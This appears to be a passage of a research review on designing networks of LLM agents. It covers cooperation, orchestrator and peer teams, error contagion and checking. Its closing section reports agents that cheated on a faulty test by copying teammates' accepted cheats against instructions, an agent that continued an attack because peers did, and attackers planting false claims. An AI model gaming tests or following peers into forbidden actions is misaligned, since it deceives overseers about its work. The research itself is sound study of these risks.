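If the ratio of the benefit of cooperating to the cost of helping one neighbour is clearly greater than an agent's number of neighbours, a fixed network may be enough, provided that tests show the agents respond to it. At lower ratios, the experiments with people favour changeable connections. The best-supported starting point for those is to let either side cut a connection, require both to agree to a new one, and let agents change connections at least every few rounds. Agents should know what their current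 partners did last time.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to AI agents. Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics and Fosters Cooperation*, give two possible explanations for the earlier results. Selfish people may cooperate to keep profitable partners, or changeable networks may help only if some people care about others, because such people attract and keep cooperative partners. If the second explanation is right, changeable connections might do little for agents that pursue only their owners' profit.

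AI agents can also switch partners much more easily than people can. A firm that leaves a supplier has to find another, negotiate terms and check quality, but an agent might do all this in seconds. Fast switching lets cooperators leave a defector sooner, but it also helps the defector find new partners to exploit.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a defector takes the benefit *b* from a new partner without paying anything, loses the partner at once, and then has to wait *w* rounds for another. It earns an average of *b* / (*w* + 1) per round, while an agent with a steady cooperative partner earns *b* − *c*. Cheating is therefore unprofitable only if

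*w* > *c* / (*b* − *c*)

If the benefit is three times the cost, a one-round wait for a new partner is enough to deter cheating. If the benefit is only 1.25 times the cost, the wait must be longer than four rounds. With no wait, an agent always gains by cheating, however large the benefit. A platform could create this delay by limiting how often an agent can take on new partners, or by showing strangers the agent's record so that fewer accept it as a partner. The record works only if agents cannot discard it by rejoining under a new name.

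An agent that can easily deal with hundreds of partners has little reason to drop a mediocre one, so the network may become as dense as it did in the first games that Wang and colleagues ran. Limiting the number of partners would force agents to choose, but if they choose freely, they may all prefer the same few. *Inequality and cooperation in social networks* describes an experiment with 1,080 people in which players sought out wealthier partners and cooperated more with them, and inequality in the network grew. On a platform, this could turn the most successful agents into hubs, even if all agents started with the same number of connections.

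## Choosing between an orchestrator, peers and a mixture

When agents work on a shared task instead of trading favours, the designer must also decide who divides the work and who checks it. These agents often have the same owner and goal, so the main danger is mistakes in the result rather than one agent exploiting another.

### Four ways to arrange a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team.

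| Arrangement | Who talks to whom | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Workers only hand in their results | Nobody |
| Centralized | Each worker talks only to an orchestrator | The orchestrator |
| Decentralized | Every agent talks to every other, as peers | The peers, by challenging each other |
| Hybrid | Workers talk to an orchestrator and, to a limited extent, to each other | The orchestrator and the peers |

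The centralized arrangement is a star graph, and the decentralized one is a complete graph. Each team had three workers or peers. An orchestrator could direct its workers for up to five rounds, and peers debated for three. In the independent arrangement, a final step joined the three results without comparing them or voting on them, so these teams had less protection against errors than isolated agents could have.

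### Results on six kinds of task

Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. All arrangements had the same prompts and tools, and they matched computing effort by giving the single agent more rounds of work. The match was only approximate, since a team with an orchestrator averaged 27.7 turns per task and a single agent averaged 7.2.

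The table compares each arrangement's success rate with the single agent's on five of the benchmarks. The differences are relative, so +80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Task | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
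| Fixing software | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

The financial questions can be split among agents. One agent can read a company's filings while others look at the news and the company's operations, and the orchestrator combines what they find. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent making a wall looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item. An orchestrator split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, two of which did unnecessary work.

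Neither an orchestrator nor peers is better in general. Across all six benchmarks, teams of peers succeeded on 47.7% of tasks, single agents on 46.6%, teams with an orchestrator on 46.3%, hybrid teams on 45.2% and independent teams on 37.0%. Combining an orchestrator with peers did not help, partly because the more complicated rules caused more misread messages and conflicting assignments.

### When a single agent does better

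Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks. At that point the agent has less to gain from help, but coordination takes as much work as before. Kim and colleagues derived this threshold from an equation they fitted to their 260 results. In the equation, adding agents has a small positive effect that shrinks as the single agent's success rate rises and turns negative above the threshold.

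This threshold is imprecise, because the small positive effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It also has exceptions. Peers outperformed a single agent at office work, even though the single agent already succeeded 62.9% of the time. On the sixth benchmark, which consists of command-line tasks, a single agent succeeded only 34.4% of the time, yet an orchestrator lowered this by 19.2%.

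Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the rule on customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, with a language model playing the customers. In 12 of the 13 comparisons that passed their technical checks, a team with an orchestrator did worse than a single agent running the same model, and in the other they tied. In two of the comparisons, the single agent's success rate was clearly below 45%, so according to the rule, a team should have helped, but it did worse by 13 and 22 percentage points.

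These teams had a limit on tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. When Yang and Shi removed the limit, the team matched the single agent in one of the two comparisons, using 5.5 times as many tokens, and still scored 10 points lower in the other. They suggest that conversations are poorly suited to teams because customers reveal what they want gradually, so an orchestrator cannot divide the work in advance.

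Gains on ordinary test questions are also modest. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues, 2026) tested debate and two other ways of calling a model several times on programming, chess and mathematics. The largest average gain over a single call was 4.6 percentage points, using roughly two to four times the tokens, and the best method depended heavily on the model. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) reports that single agents did better than multi-agent systems when both were allowed the same amount of thinking.

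A model can also be too weak to benefit from a team. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared systems of one to seven agents. Larger teams improved accuracy only if the model had a minimum level of ability, and a medium-sized team did best.

The best result for central control comes from Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*. They wrote financial puzzles that required searching long price tables to work out which investor reached a profit target first. When OpenAI's GPT-5 answered each puzzle five times and took the most common answer, it was right 57.0% of the time. A hand-designed team of GPT-5 agents was right 96.5% of the time at a similar cost.

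In this team, one agent turned the puzzle into a structured plan. Ordinary software then gave each investor's case to a pair of agents, one to find the prices and one to do the arithmetic, and compared the results. The single model was already above the 45% threshold, so how cleanly a task divides can matter more than how well one agent does it. However, Jwalapuram and colleagues built these puzzles to suit a team.

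### Predicting the best arrangement

Kim and colleagues report that their equation predicts the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the configurations they held back when fitting it, compared with 20% for random guessing. Yet the equation explains only about 37% of the variation in success rates on held-back data (R-squared = 0.373).

Both figures can be correct, because finding the best arrangement only requires ranking them in the right order. If the equation overestimates all five success rates by 20 points, the best arrangement still has the highest predicted rate. A designer can therefore give the equation's ranking more weight than its forecast of how often the team will succeed.

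Even the ranking is less reliable than 87% suggests, because the held-back configurations came from the same benchmarks as the rest. Kim and colleagues also tried the equation on three newer models doing web research. It ranked hybrid teams first for all three, with a predicted success rate of 56%. Hybrid teams succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, while the best teams, which had either an orchestrator or peers, succeeded 48% to 50% of the time.

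Measurements of how the agents coordinate also add little to the forecast. A simpler equation using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents has an R-squared of 0.360. So it makes sense to use the equation to choose a few candidates, then test them on the real task alongside a single agent with the same budget.

### What the seventeen-fold error figure measures

The best-known number from this research is an error amplification factor of 17.2 for independent agents, compared with 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. Independent agents cannot have given 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent, because the single agent already failed on 53.4% of tasks.

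The factor is a trace-level measure, which Kim and colleagues estimated from records of the agents' work. It represents the extra work that coordination failures cause. They also define a task-level factor, the team's rate of failed tasks divided by the single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates above give a task-level factor of 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for teams with an orchestrator. An orchestrator therefore reduced failed tasks by about 15% compared with independent agents, a much smaller difference than that between the trace-level factors of 17.2 and 4.4.

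Later work has sometimes confused the two measures. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) cites the figure as evidence that uncoordinated systems amplify errors more than seventeenfold.

### How much a checker helps

A simple calculation shows why checking can still be valuable. Suppose that five workers each do one part of a task and each fails with probability 0.1. The chance that at least one part fails is

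1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

Now suppose that an orchestrator checks every part, catches 80% of the failures and has the workers correct them. Each part then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 of failing unnoticed, and the chance that at least one bad part gets through is

1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.096

The checker reduces the failure rate from 41% to about 10%. This assumes that workers fail independently and that the checker is equally likely to catch each failure. These assumptions may not hold when the agents run on the same model, because the checker can misread a document in the same way the worker did.

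If half of the failures come from blind spots that the checker shares, it catches none of those and 80% of the rest. Each part then fails unnoticed with probability 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.06, and at least one failure goes unnoticed 27% of the time. If the checker shares all the workers' blind spots, that rate returns to 41%.

Jwalapuram and colleagues found signs of this problem in systems that assemble teams automatically. In one, agents running on GPT-5 agreed immediately and unanimously in more than 90% of cases, despite having different roles. In another, a checker running on the older GPT-4o picked the first of nine candidate answers more than 45% of the time. The researchers attribute this largely to the answer's position in the list.

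The assumption that a checker catches 80% of failures may also be optimistic. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, having agents check each other's work reduced factual errors by an average of 22.7%. A checker that caught only 22.7% of failures would lower the 41% in the example to 33%.

One remedy is to run the checker on a different model. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) cites evidence that debating and revising answers harms them less in groups of different models than in groups of identical ones. The other model also has to be good enough. Kim and colleagues found that teams combining different models under an orchestrator scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up entirely of the stronger model.

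A checker can also use methods that don't depend on a model's judgement, for example running the code or recalculating a total. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) similarly recommends tools that ground the agents' work and explicit ways to verify it, because agents can reinforce each other's misconceptions. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, accounts for correlated errors when calculating how much a second approval reduces failures. A designer can estimate the correlation by giving the checker work with known mistakes, including ones its own model tends to make.

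### Why the star theorem does not rule out orchestrators

The theorem that selection never favours cooperation on a star applies to agents that help their neighbours at a loss to themselves and then compete to have their strategies copied. An orchestrator assigns and checks work instead of copying the strategy of the worker with the highest payoff. The workers follow instructions because of their training and prompts, so a worker that makes an extra effort does not lose its place to a lazier one.

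The theorem could become relevant if an operator made the workers compete. Suppose the operator regularly copied the settings of the worker with the best individual score to the orchestrator, and from there to the other workers. A worker that spent part of its budget helping others would score lower, and its settings would tend to disappear. Scoring the team's result instead of individual results would avoid this.

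### The cost of central control

An orchestrator's main weakness is that it is a single point of failure. If it misunderstands the request 5% of the time, checking the workers does not help in those cases. In the earlier example with an independent checker, the overall failure rate would rise from about 10% to 14%. An orchestrator is also an attractive target for anyone who wants to take over the whole team.

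The customer-service experiment shows how one design fault at the centre can affect the whole system. Yang and Shi's orchestrator planned changes to the company's database, but only a separate database agent could see the descriptions of the tools needed to make them. As a result, only 25% of the orchestrator's orders went through exactly as written. Another 13% named a tool that did not exist, and the database agent refused or redirected 41%. In a small trial, showing the orchestrator the tool descriptions raised the share that went through as written to 72%, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with this change.

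The researchers also tested a single agent that planned and reviewed its own work with the same token limit as the team. In the two comparisons below 45%, it succeeded 36% and 27% of the time, compared with 12% and 19% for the team. The loss therefore came from dividing the work or from hiding the tool descriptions from the planner, rather than from the extra planning.

Peers have no single point of failure, but they need many more connections as the team grows. Ten peers have 45 connections, while an orchestrator with ten workers has ten. Every peer also has more messages to read, and mistakes can spread by more routes. If a task always divides the same way, ordinary software can do the orchestrator's routine work, as it did in the hand-designed team for the financial puzzles.

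### Systems that generate a topology for each task

A designer can train a system to generate a new arrangement for every task instead of choosing a single one. *TopoDIM* (Sun, Ding and colleagues, 2026) starts with five agents and uses a neural network to choose whether and how each pair should interact. One agent can build on another's answer, criticize it so the other agent revises it, or debate it for two rounds. The system keeps only the connections to which the network assigns the highest confidence. Small networks inside the agents then learn to imitate these choices, so the agents can form connections without a central controller.

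During training, the network receives this reward:

reward = λ × (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) + (1 − λ) × (diversity of connection types)

Diversity is zero if all the connections are of one type and highest, at about 1.1, if the three types are equally common. Sun and colleagues tried values of λ (lambda) from 0.3 to 0.8. At 0.3, a right answer adds 0.3 to the reward, while an even mix of connections adds as much as 0.77, so training rewards the network for mixing connection types as well as for getting answers right.

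On questions in mathematics, coding and general knowledge, TopoDIM used 46.41% fewer tokens than earlier methods and improved average accuracy by 1.50%. With one model, for example, TopoDIM's accuracy was 90.32%, compared with 88.98% for the best earlier method. The same model working alone scored 86.13%, but it had only one attempt at each question.

A fairer comparison would give the single model several attempts and take the most common answer. Jwalapuram and colleagues made this comparison for six other systems that design teams automatically. Most of them did worse than a single model with five attempts, although they cost up to ten times as much. Half of the final designs from one system just ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers.

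Accuracy on such tasks also does not measure cooperation when interests conflict, because all the agents in these tests are working towards the same right answer and none has to give anything up for another. If a topology improves mathematics scores, that is no evidence that it would lead suppliers' agents to share scarce stock at their own expense.

To generate topologies for a marketplace, a designer would have to train the system on situations where agents can gain by defecting. The reward would also have to include effects on outsiders, for the same reason as with the planner McKee and colleagues trained.

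## Keeping errors from spreading between agents

Agents with no reason to deceive anyone can still mislead each other, because one agent's output becomes another's input. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes four agents working in a chain on a financial report. The first gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The second uses the wrong figure to calculate that costs rose by 8.3%. The third writes that the company faced serious cost pressure. The fourth has no source documents and checks only whether the text is consistent. It approves the text because the later claims are consistent with the wrong figure.

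### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists measure a disease's spread by how many people each patient infects, and the same measure works for errors. An error's reproduction number is the average number of agents that one misled agent newly misleads. It describes the spread of a single false statement, whereas Kim and colleagues' error amplification factors compare whole arrangements of agents.

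If every agent has three readers and each reader adopts an error with probability 0.2, an agent with the error misleads 0.6 others on average. The error reaches about 1.5 other agents in total (0.6 + 0.36 + 0.22 + …) and tends to die out. With six readers per agent, each misleads 1.2 others on average, and the error can keep spreading until there are no new agents to mislead. Even then, there is about a 26% chance (0.8⁶) that none of the first six readers adopts it.

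In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured how often 23 models that anyone can download adopted wrong answers attributed to other models. Each model answered a question alone, then again after reading that other models had given a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often models switched from a correct answer to that wrong one. The last column is calculated from the first.

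| Questions | One wrong peer | Four wrong peers | Readers needed for a reproduction number above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.2% | 22.8% | 9 |
| Hard science (GPQA) | 36.5% | 54.8% | 3 |
| Factual recall (SimpleQA) | 42.5% | 71.0% | 3 |

Models gave up correct answers most often when they could not check them themselves, as with a date they had to remember. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, which inflates the figures in the first two rows. Four wrong peers also overturned fewer answers than they would have if each had persuaded independently. Independent persuasion would have overturned about 38% of the general-knowledge answers and 89% of the recalled facts. Simple models of how errors spread that count every exposure separately may therefore overstate how fast an error grows once several agents hold it.

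### Why hubs raise the number

Suppose ten agents form a ring, each reads its two neighbours, and the adoption probability is 0.4. The reproduction number is then 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Rearranging the agents into a star removes one connection but raises the reproduction number to 1.2. A misled hub misleads an average of 9 × 0.4 = 3.6 outer agents, and a misled outer agent misleads the hub with probability 0.4, so the error multiplies by 3.6 × 0.4 = 1.44 over two steps, or by 1.2 per step.

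Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, give the general formula for agents that are equally easy to mislead:

reproduction number = *q* × τ × ρ

Here *q* is the chance that an agent adopts an error it receives, and τ (tau) is the average number of times a misled agent sends the error along each connection before it is corrected. The last factor, ρ (rho), is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records who is connected to whom. If all agents have the same number of neighbours, ρ equals that number. Otherwise, it is higher than the average number of neighbours. For a given average, the product is therefore lowest when all agents have the same number of neighbours. The product describes only early growth, since a small network soon runs out of agents to mislead.

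In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted an outdated notice about a data source in two popular software frameworks that arrange agents in a star. A notice planted at the hub reached every agent in both frameworks. One planted at an outer agent reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other.

### Thinning a network from fully connected to a chain

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, tested the effect of removing connections between agents. Six agents running on GPT-3.5, a now very old model, answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The researchers began with a fully connected network and removed connections at random until only a chain remained. For each network, they took 500 questions that the team had answered correctly, instructed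 one agent to give a wrong answer, and recorded whether the team's final answer became wrong.

Their measure scores each agent 1 if its error flips the final answer and 0 if not, divides that score by the square root of the agent's degree, and averages the results over all six agents. This average was up to 19% lower in the chain than in the fully connected network.

The share of answers that flipped must have fallen by more than this, because a flip counts as 0.71 or 1 in the chain but only 0.45 in the fully connected network, where every agent has five neighbours. If all six agents were equally likely to flip the answer, the share would have fallen by about 55%.

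The other half of the study gave one agent the right answer to each of 500 questions that the team had got wrong. The fully connected network scored 10.5% higher than the chain, which by the same calculation means useful corrections got through about twice as often. Sparse networks block good information along with bad, and Shen and colleagues found that moderately sparse ones were the most accurate. However, as the survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out, Shen and colleagues selected the questions separately for each network, so some of the differences may come from the questions.

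The effect on accuracy was small. In a further test with GPT-4o on six sets of questions, random networks averaged 85.3%, chains 84.5% and fully connected networks 82.2%. A single model that answered each question several times and chose its most common answer scored 83.9%. Shen and colleagues recommend many connections around accurate agents and few around error-prone ones, which requires the designer to know how accurate each agent is.

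### Rings, full connection and hubs

*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) used newer models. Six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds of discussion. Jamshidi compared a ring, a fully connected network and a scale-free network, in which a few agents are hubs.

| Network | Accuracy | Reproduction number |
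|---|---|---|
| Ring | 84.2% | 0.86 |
| Fully connected | 80.8% | 1.13 |
| Scale-free | 79.5% | 1.21 |

The order fits the theory, but in these runs an attacker was planting false claims. With no attacker, the reproduction number was far below 1, so the agents' own mistakes tended to die out. Its exact value is uncertain, because one of the paper's tables gives 0.34 and another gives 0.04. Jamshidi does not report whether the network mattered in the runs without an attacker.

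Longer discussion made things worse, raising the number from 0.78 with one round to 1.08 with five and 1.32 with ten. Under attack, the number also rose from 0.89 with three agents to 1.31 with twelve. A designer who cannot change the network can therefore still reduce the risk by ending the discussion sooner.

### Message volume, and when communication is worth the risk

Extra connections raise the reproduction number only if they carry extra messages. Niu and colleagues compare two cases. In the first, every connection carries the same number of messages, as when an agent posts its full answer to everyone who can read it. In the second, each sender divides a fixed number of messages among its recipients. Suppose a misled agent in the second case can send six messages before someone corrects it, and each has a 0.2 chance of misleading its reader. It misleads about 1.2 agents whether it writes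 to six agents once or to three agents twice. With a fixed total, the formula therefore gives the same reproduction number for every network, even one with hubs.

Jamshidi's results fall between these cases. An error's chance of crossing a given connection was about 0.43 in the ring, where each agent read two others, compared with 0.23 in the fully connected network, where each read five. Agents with more to read apparently took less from each source.

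Niu and colleagues also ask when a network can be both accurate and safe. In their example, each of 32 agents is right 65% of the time on its own, and takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours'. An agent needs at least 16 neighbours for this vote to be right 90% of the time. The table shows which networks meet this target and keep the reproduction number below 1, assuming a misled agent passes its error along each connection 0.12 times on average.

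| Chance of adopting an error received | Reproduction number with 16 neighbours | Neighbours per agent that meet both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 16 or more |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | None |

When agents are easily misled, no network is good enough, so the designer has to make the agents better at rejecting errors or drop the discussion. The example assumes that answers are independent. Agents that share blind spots would need more neighbours to reach the target, and might never reach it.

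Hubs reduce the benefit of communication as well as raising its risk. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, calculate how many independent opinions a group really pools when agents repeatedly average their views with their neighbours, giving each equal weight:

effective number of opinions = (sum of all degrees)² / (sum of all squared degrees)

A ring of ten agents pools all ten opinions, but a star of ten pools the equivalent of only 18² / 90 = 3.6, because the hub's opinion counts for half of the result.

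Niu and colleagues also ran a small experiment with six copies of the model Grok 4.3. One agent made a false claim, which misled an average of 0.667 neighbours when the agent had two, 1.333 when it had four and 1.667 when it had five, a third of the neighbours in each case. The prompts stated how reliable each source was, and a third of the agents had a source less reliable than the false claim, so the researchers treat the result as a check that the model follows instructions. The experiment does show that a false claim can mislead more than one neighbour on average without spreading to the whole group. Even when all the agents were connected, the claim never spread beyond the third with less reliable sources.

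### How many sources each agent reads

A designer can use the adoption rate on the actual task to limit how many sources each agent has, so that the reproduction number stays below 1. The rates that Hussain and Nielbo measured would allow two sources per agent for recalled facts and several more for questions that agents can work out themselves. The designer should also limit how many agents read any one agent directly, because limiting sources is not enough if every agent picks the same one.

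When agents have too few sources, corrections do not reach them, and the logs contain a wrong final answer to a question that one agent had answered correctly. Having too many sources leads agents that first disagreed to repeat the same wrong statement, which can be traced in the logs to one message.

Removing connections cannot help if the agents share an error from the start. Kurni (2026) notes in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* that agents relying on the same faulty document may all repeat its error, so a large majority can reflect a single mistake. Removing connections can even do harm. In one case in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the only remaining path carried a misreading of the question.

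Telling agents to be more sceptical leads to the same trade-off as removing connections. The strongest earlier method that Hussain and Nielbo tested was an instruction to reflect. With it, models kept 7.9 percentage points more of their correct general-knowledge answers when peers were wrong, but accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections when peers were right. Asking models to reason step by step before answering helped them both keep correct answers and accept corrections, but only in subjects where they could reliably derive the answer.

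### Where to put an independent check

Checks work best before other agents build on a result. Singh and Pawar planted 346 wrong figures in the first agent's output and used ordinary software to compare later figures with reference values. Without a check, 60.7% of the errors survived to the final report, compared with 58.4% with a check at the end and 16.2% with a check after every agent. The first check alone caught 75.4% of the errors, and all the checks together caught 76.9%, so a designer who can add only one should put it right after the agent that collects the facts.

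The comparison is a little unfair to the final check, which could flag an error but not get it corrected. A final check that could send the report back would do better. But errors also became harder to find as the work passed from agent to agent. A GPT-4o judge without reference values spotted 72.0% of them in the first agent's output and 50.9% in the last agent's.

In a star network, the natural place for a check is between the hub and its workers, because everything the hub sends out reaches all of them. Here too, the longer an error goes uncorrected, the more work builds on it. In a test by Xie and colleagues, agents had done one round of work based on the error when it was corrected at the second step, and an average of 3.9 rounds when it was corrected at the sixth.

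An error can go uncorrected even after a check catches it. In about a third of the cases that Singh and Pawar's checks caught, the next agent dropped the wrong figure but did not use the correct one, which left a gap in the report. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) studies another problem, in which a check depends on the same broken tool as the work it examines. Bad work then passes the check with no visible sign of a problem, so the designer should repeat a sample of checks with a different tool and look for disagreements.

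### When agents should answer before seeing other answers

Agents that are meant to check each other should each record an answer before reading the others' answers. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), agents chose and recommended songs one after another, in tests using 13 different models. When agents could see how often earlier agents had recommended each song, the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the songs' own appeal did for 12 of the 13 models. When the most recommended songs were also listed first, this was true of all 13. Reasoning models followed the crowd less. Song choice is a matter of taste, so the experiment does not show how often a group of agents would settle on a false statement.

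Simultaneous discussion has a similar effect. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had 25 agents discuss contested questions for ten rounds and compared them with the same agents rewriting their answers alone. The groups ended with less variety of opinion in 98 of 108 runs, and in 53 runs every agent that took a side took the same one. The models were small, and even the agents working alone lost 44% of their variety.

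Having agents answer separately first does not help if they all make the same mistake, in which case the designer will see nearly identical answers before any discussion. It also delays corrections, so for questions with a right answer, it makes sense to let agents exchange views afterwards and to keep both sets of answers. If varied first answers regularly become unanimous wrong ones, the discussion is doing harm, and a vote on the first answers would be safer.

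Keeping both sets also lets a designer measure the adoption rate. The designer should use test questions with known answers and count only changes from right to wrong, because *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) found that some of the changes agents make after reading each other's reasoning are corrections.

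## Containing misconduct and deliberate takeover

Agents can also pick up behaviour from each other that their instructions forbid. Anderson (2026) reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that during the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, one of OpenAI's agents reasoned that it should carry on because its peers were doing the same. Anderson adds that the strength of this influence is unclear, because the agents probably found their shared message board only when they were already looking for ways to cheat. To separate the influence of peers from an agent's existing inclination to cheat, a researcher has to control what each agent sees.

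### A cheat that teammates can copy

Vaid (2026) did this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking is earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how work is graded. All 17 experiments were preregistered, meaning Vaid committed to the design and predictions in advance.

Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway, or stop and report the problem. A cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test required.

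Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code teammates submitted in the previous round. Software marked each submission accepted if it passed the visible tests and rejected otherwise. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

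One example of an accepted cheat was usually enough to lead agents to cheat. The table shows how often agents cheated in a later experiment, by the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | None | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna cheated 44% of the time with no cheat in view, largely because one sentence in the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. In another experiment, 30 of 68 single agents given that sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence. Agents seem to have taken the sentence as permission to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

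Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on new work. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of them cheated even though the record was now empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so a designer can remove most of this effect by starting each task with a new agent.

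### Cheating in networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round, and no submission was marked as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest code. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On the first of two programming problems, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent.

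Copying does not explain all of this cheating. The planted cheater had six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 agents under test in each network, yet 11% cheated in the first round. Failure may have prompted the rest. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none did after seeing an empty record. The result also depended on the problem, since none of the 3,055 agents on the second one cheated. If the 2% figure includes those agents, the gap on the first problem alone was smaller than the one between 44% and 2%.

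Cheating reached 34% of agents in random networks and 26% in clustered ones. Judging by the published counts, these figures appear to come from only two networks of each kind, and Vaid notes that the design had little power to detect such a difference.

Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, found the opposite pattern for beliefs. They placed 30 agents running on a small model in networks with equal numbers of connections and started a claim among a few of them. The claim reached an average of 67% of agents in clustered networks and 43% in random ones.

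Both results may be right. Banerjee and Moghaddas's agents usually needed several neighbours to endorse a claim before they adopted it, and in a clustered network the same few agents can reinforce each other. Most of Vaid's agents needed only one example, and random connections carry a single example to new parts of the network sooner. A designer should therefore measure how many examples it takes to change an agent's behaviour before choosing a clustered network as protection.

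### Why hard tasks and orchestrators can favour cheats

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, calculated when cheating grows as agents learn from each other's work. In their model, each agent sees *k* earlier submissions that passed a flawed test. When cheats are rare, each round multiplies their share of the passing work by

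*k* × θ / *u*

Here θ is the chance that an agent copies a cheat when exactly one of its examples is a cheat, and *u* is the chance that it passes honestly when none is. If an agent sees five examples, copies a lone cheat 10% of the time and passes honestly 60% of the time, the factor is 0.83 and cheating fades. On a harder task, where it passes honestly only 30% of the time, the factor is 1.67 and cheating grows. A team is most at risk when it has few honest solutions to share, because honest solutions dilute the cheats.

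Cheating agents can also gain influence over the rest of the team. Hu and colleagues had orchestrators assign each task to one of four coding agents after reviewing the agents' past work. One of the four had learned to cheat during training. Several orchestrators chose it more often than an otherwise identical honest agent because its record of passed tests looked better. The orchestrators didn't cheat themselves, but their choices would expose the other agents to more of the cheater's code.

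### Overturning what a population has agreed on

A few agents that never change their behaviour can be enough to change everyone else's, so an attacker may not need to persuade agents to break a rule. Passaro and colleagues measured how many such agents this takes, using the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to produce the same word.

Their simulations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents used tables from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025). The tables record how likely a model is to choose each of two words after every possible sequence of its last five interactions. They cover Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4, which are now old models.

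Passaro and colleagues compared a fully connected population with three sparser networks. In one, connections were spread very unevenly, with a few large hubs. In another they were spread nearly evenly, and in the last every agent had exactly four neighbours. For three of the models, agents agreed fastest in the fully connected population, next fastest in the uneven network and slowest with four neighbours each. Hubs settled on a word slightly before other agents because they interacted far more often. However, the uneven network had almost twice as many connections per agent as the nearly even one, so hubs may not be the only reason it was faster.

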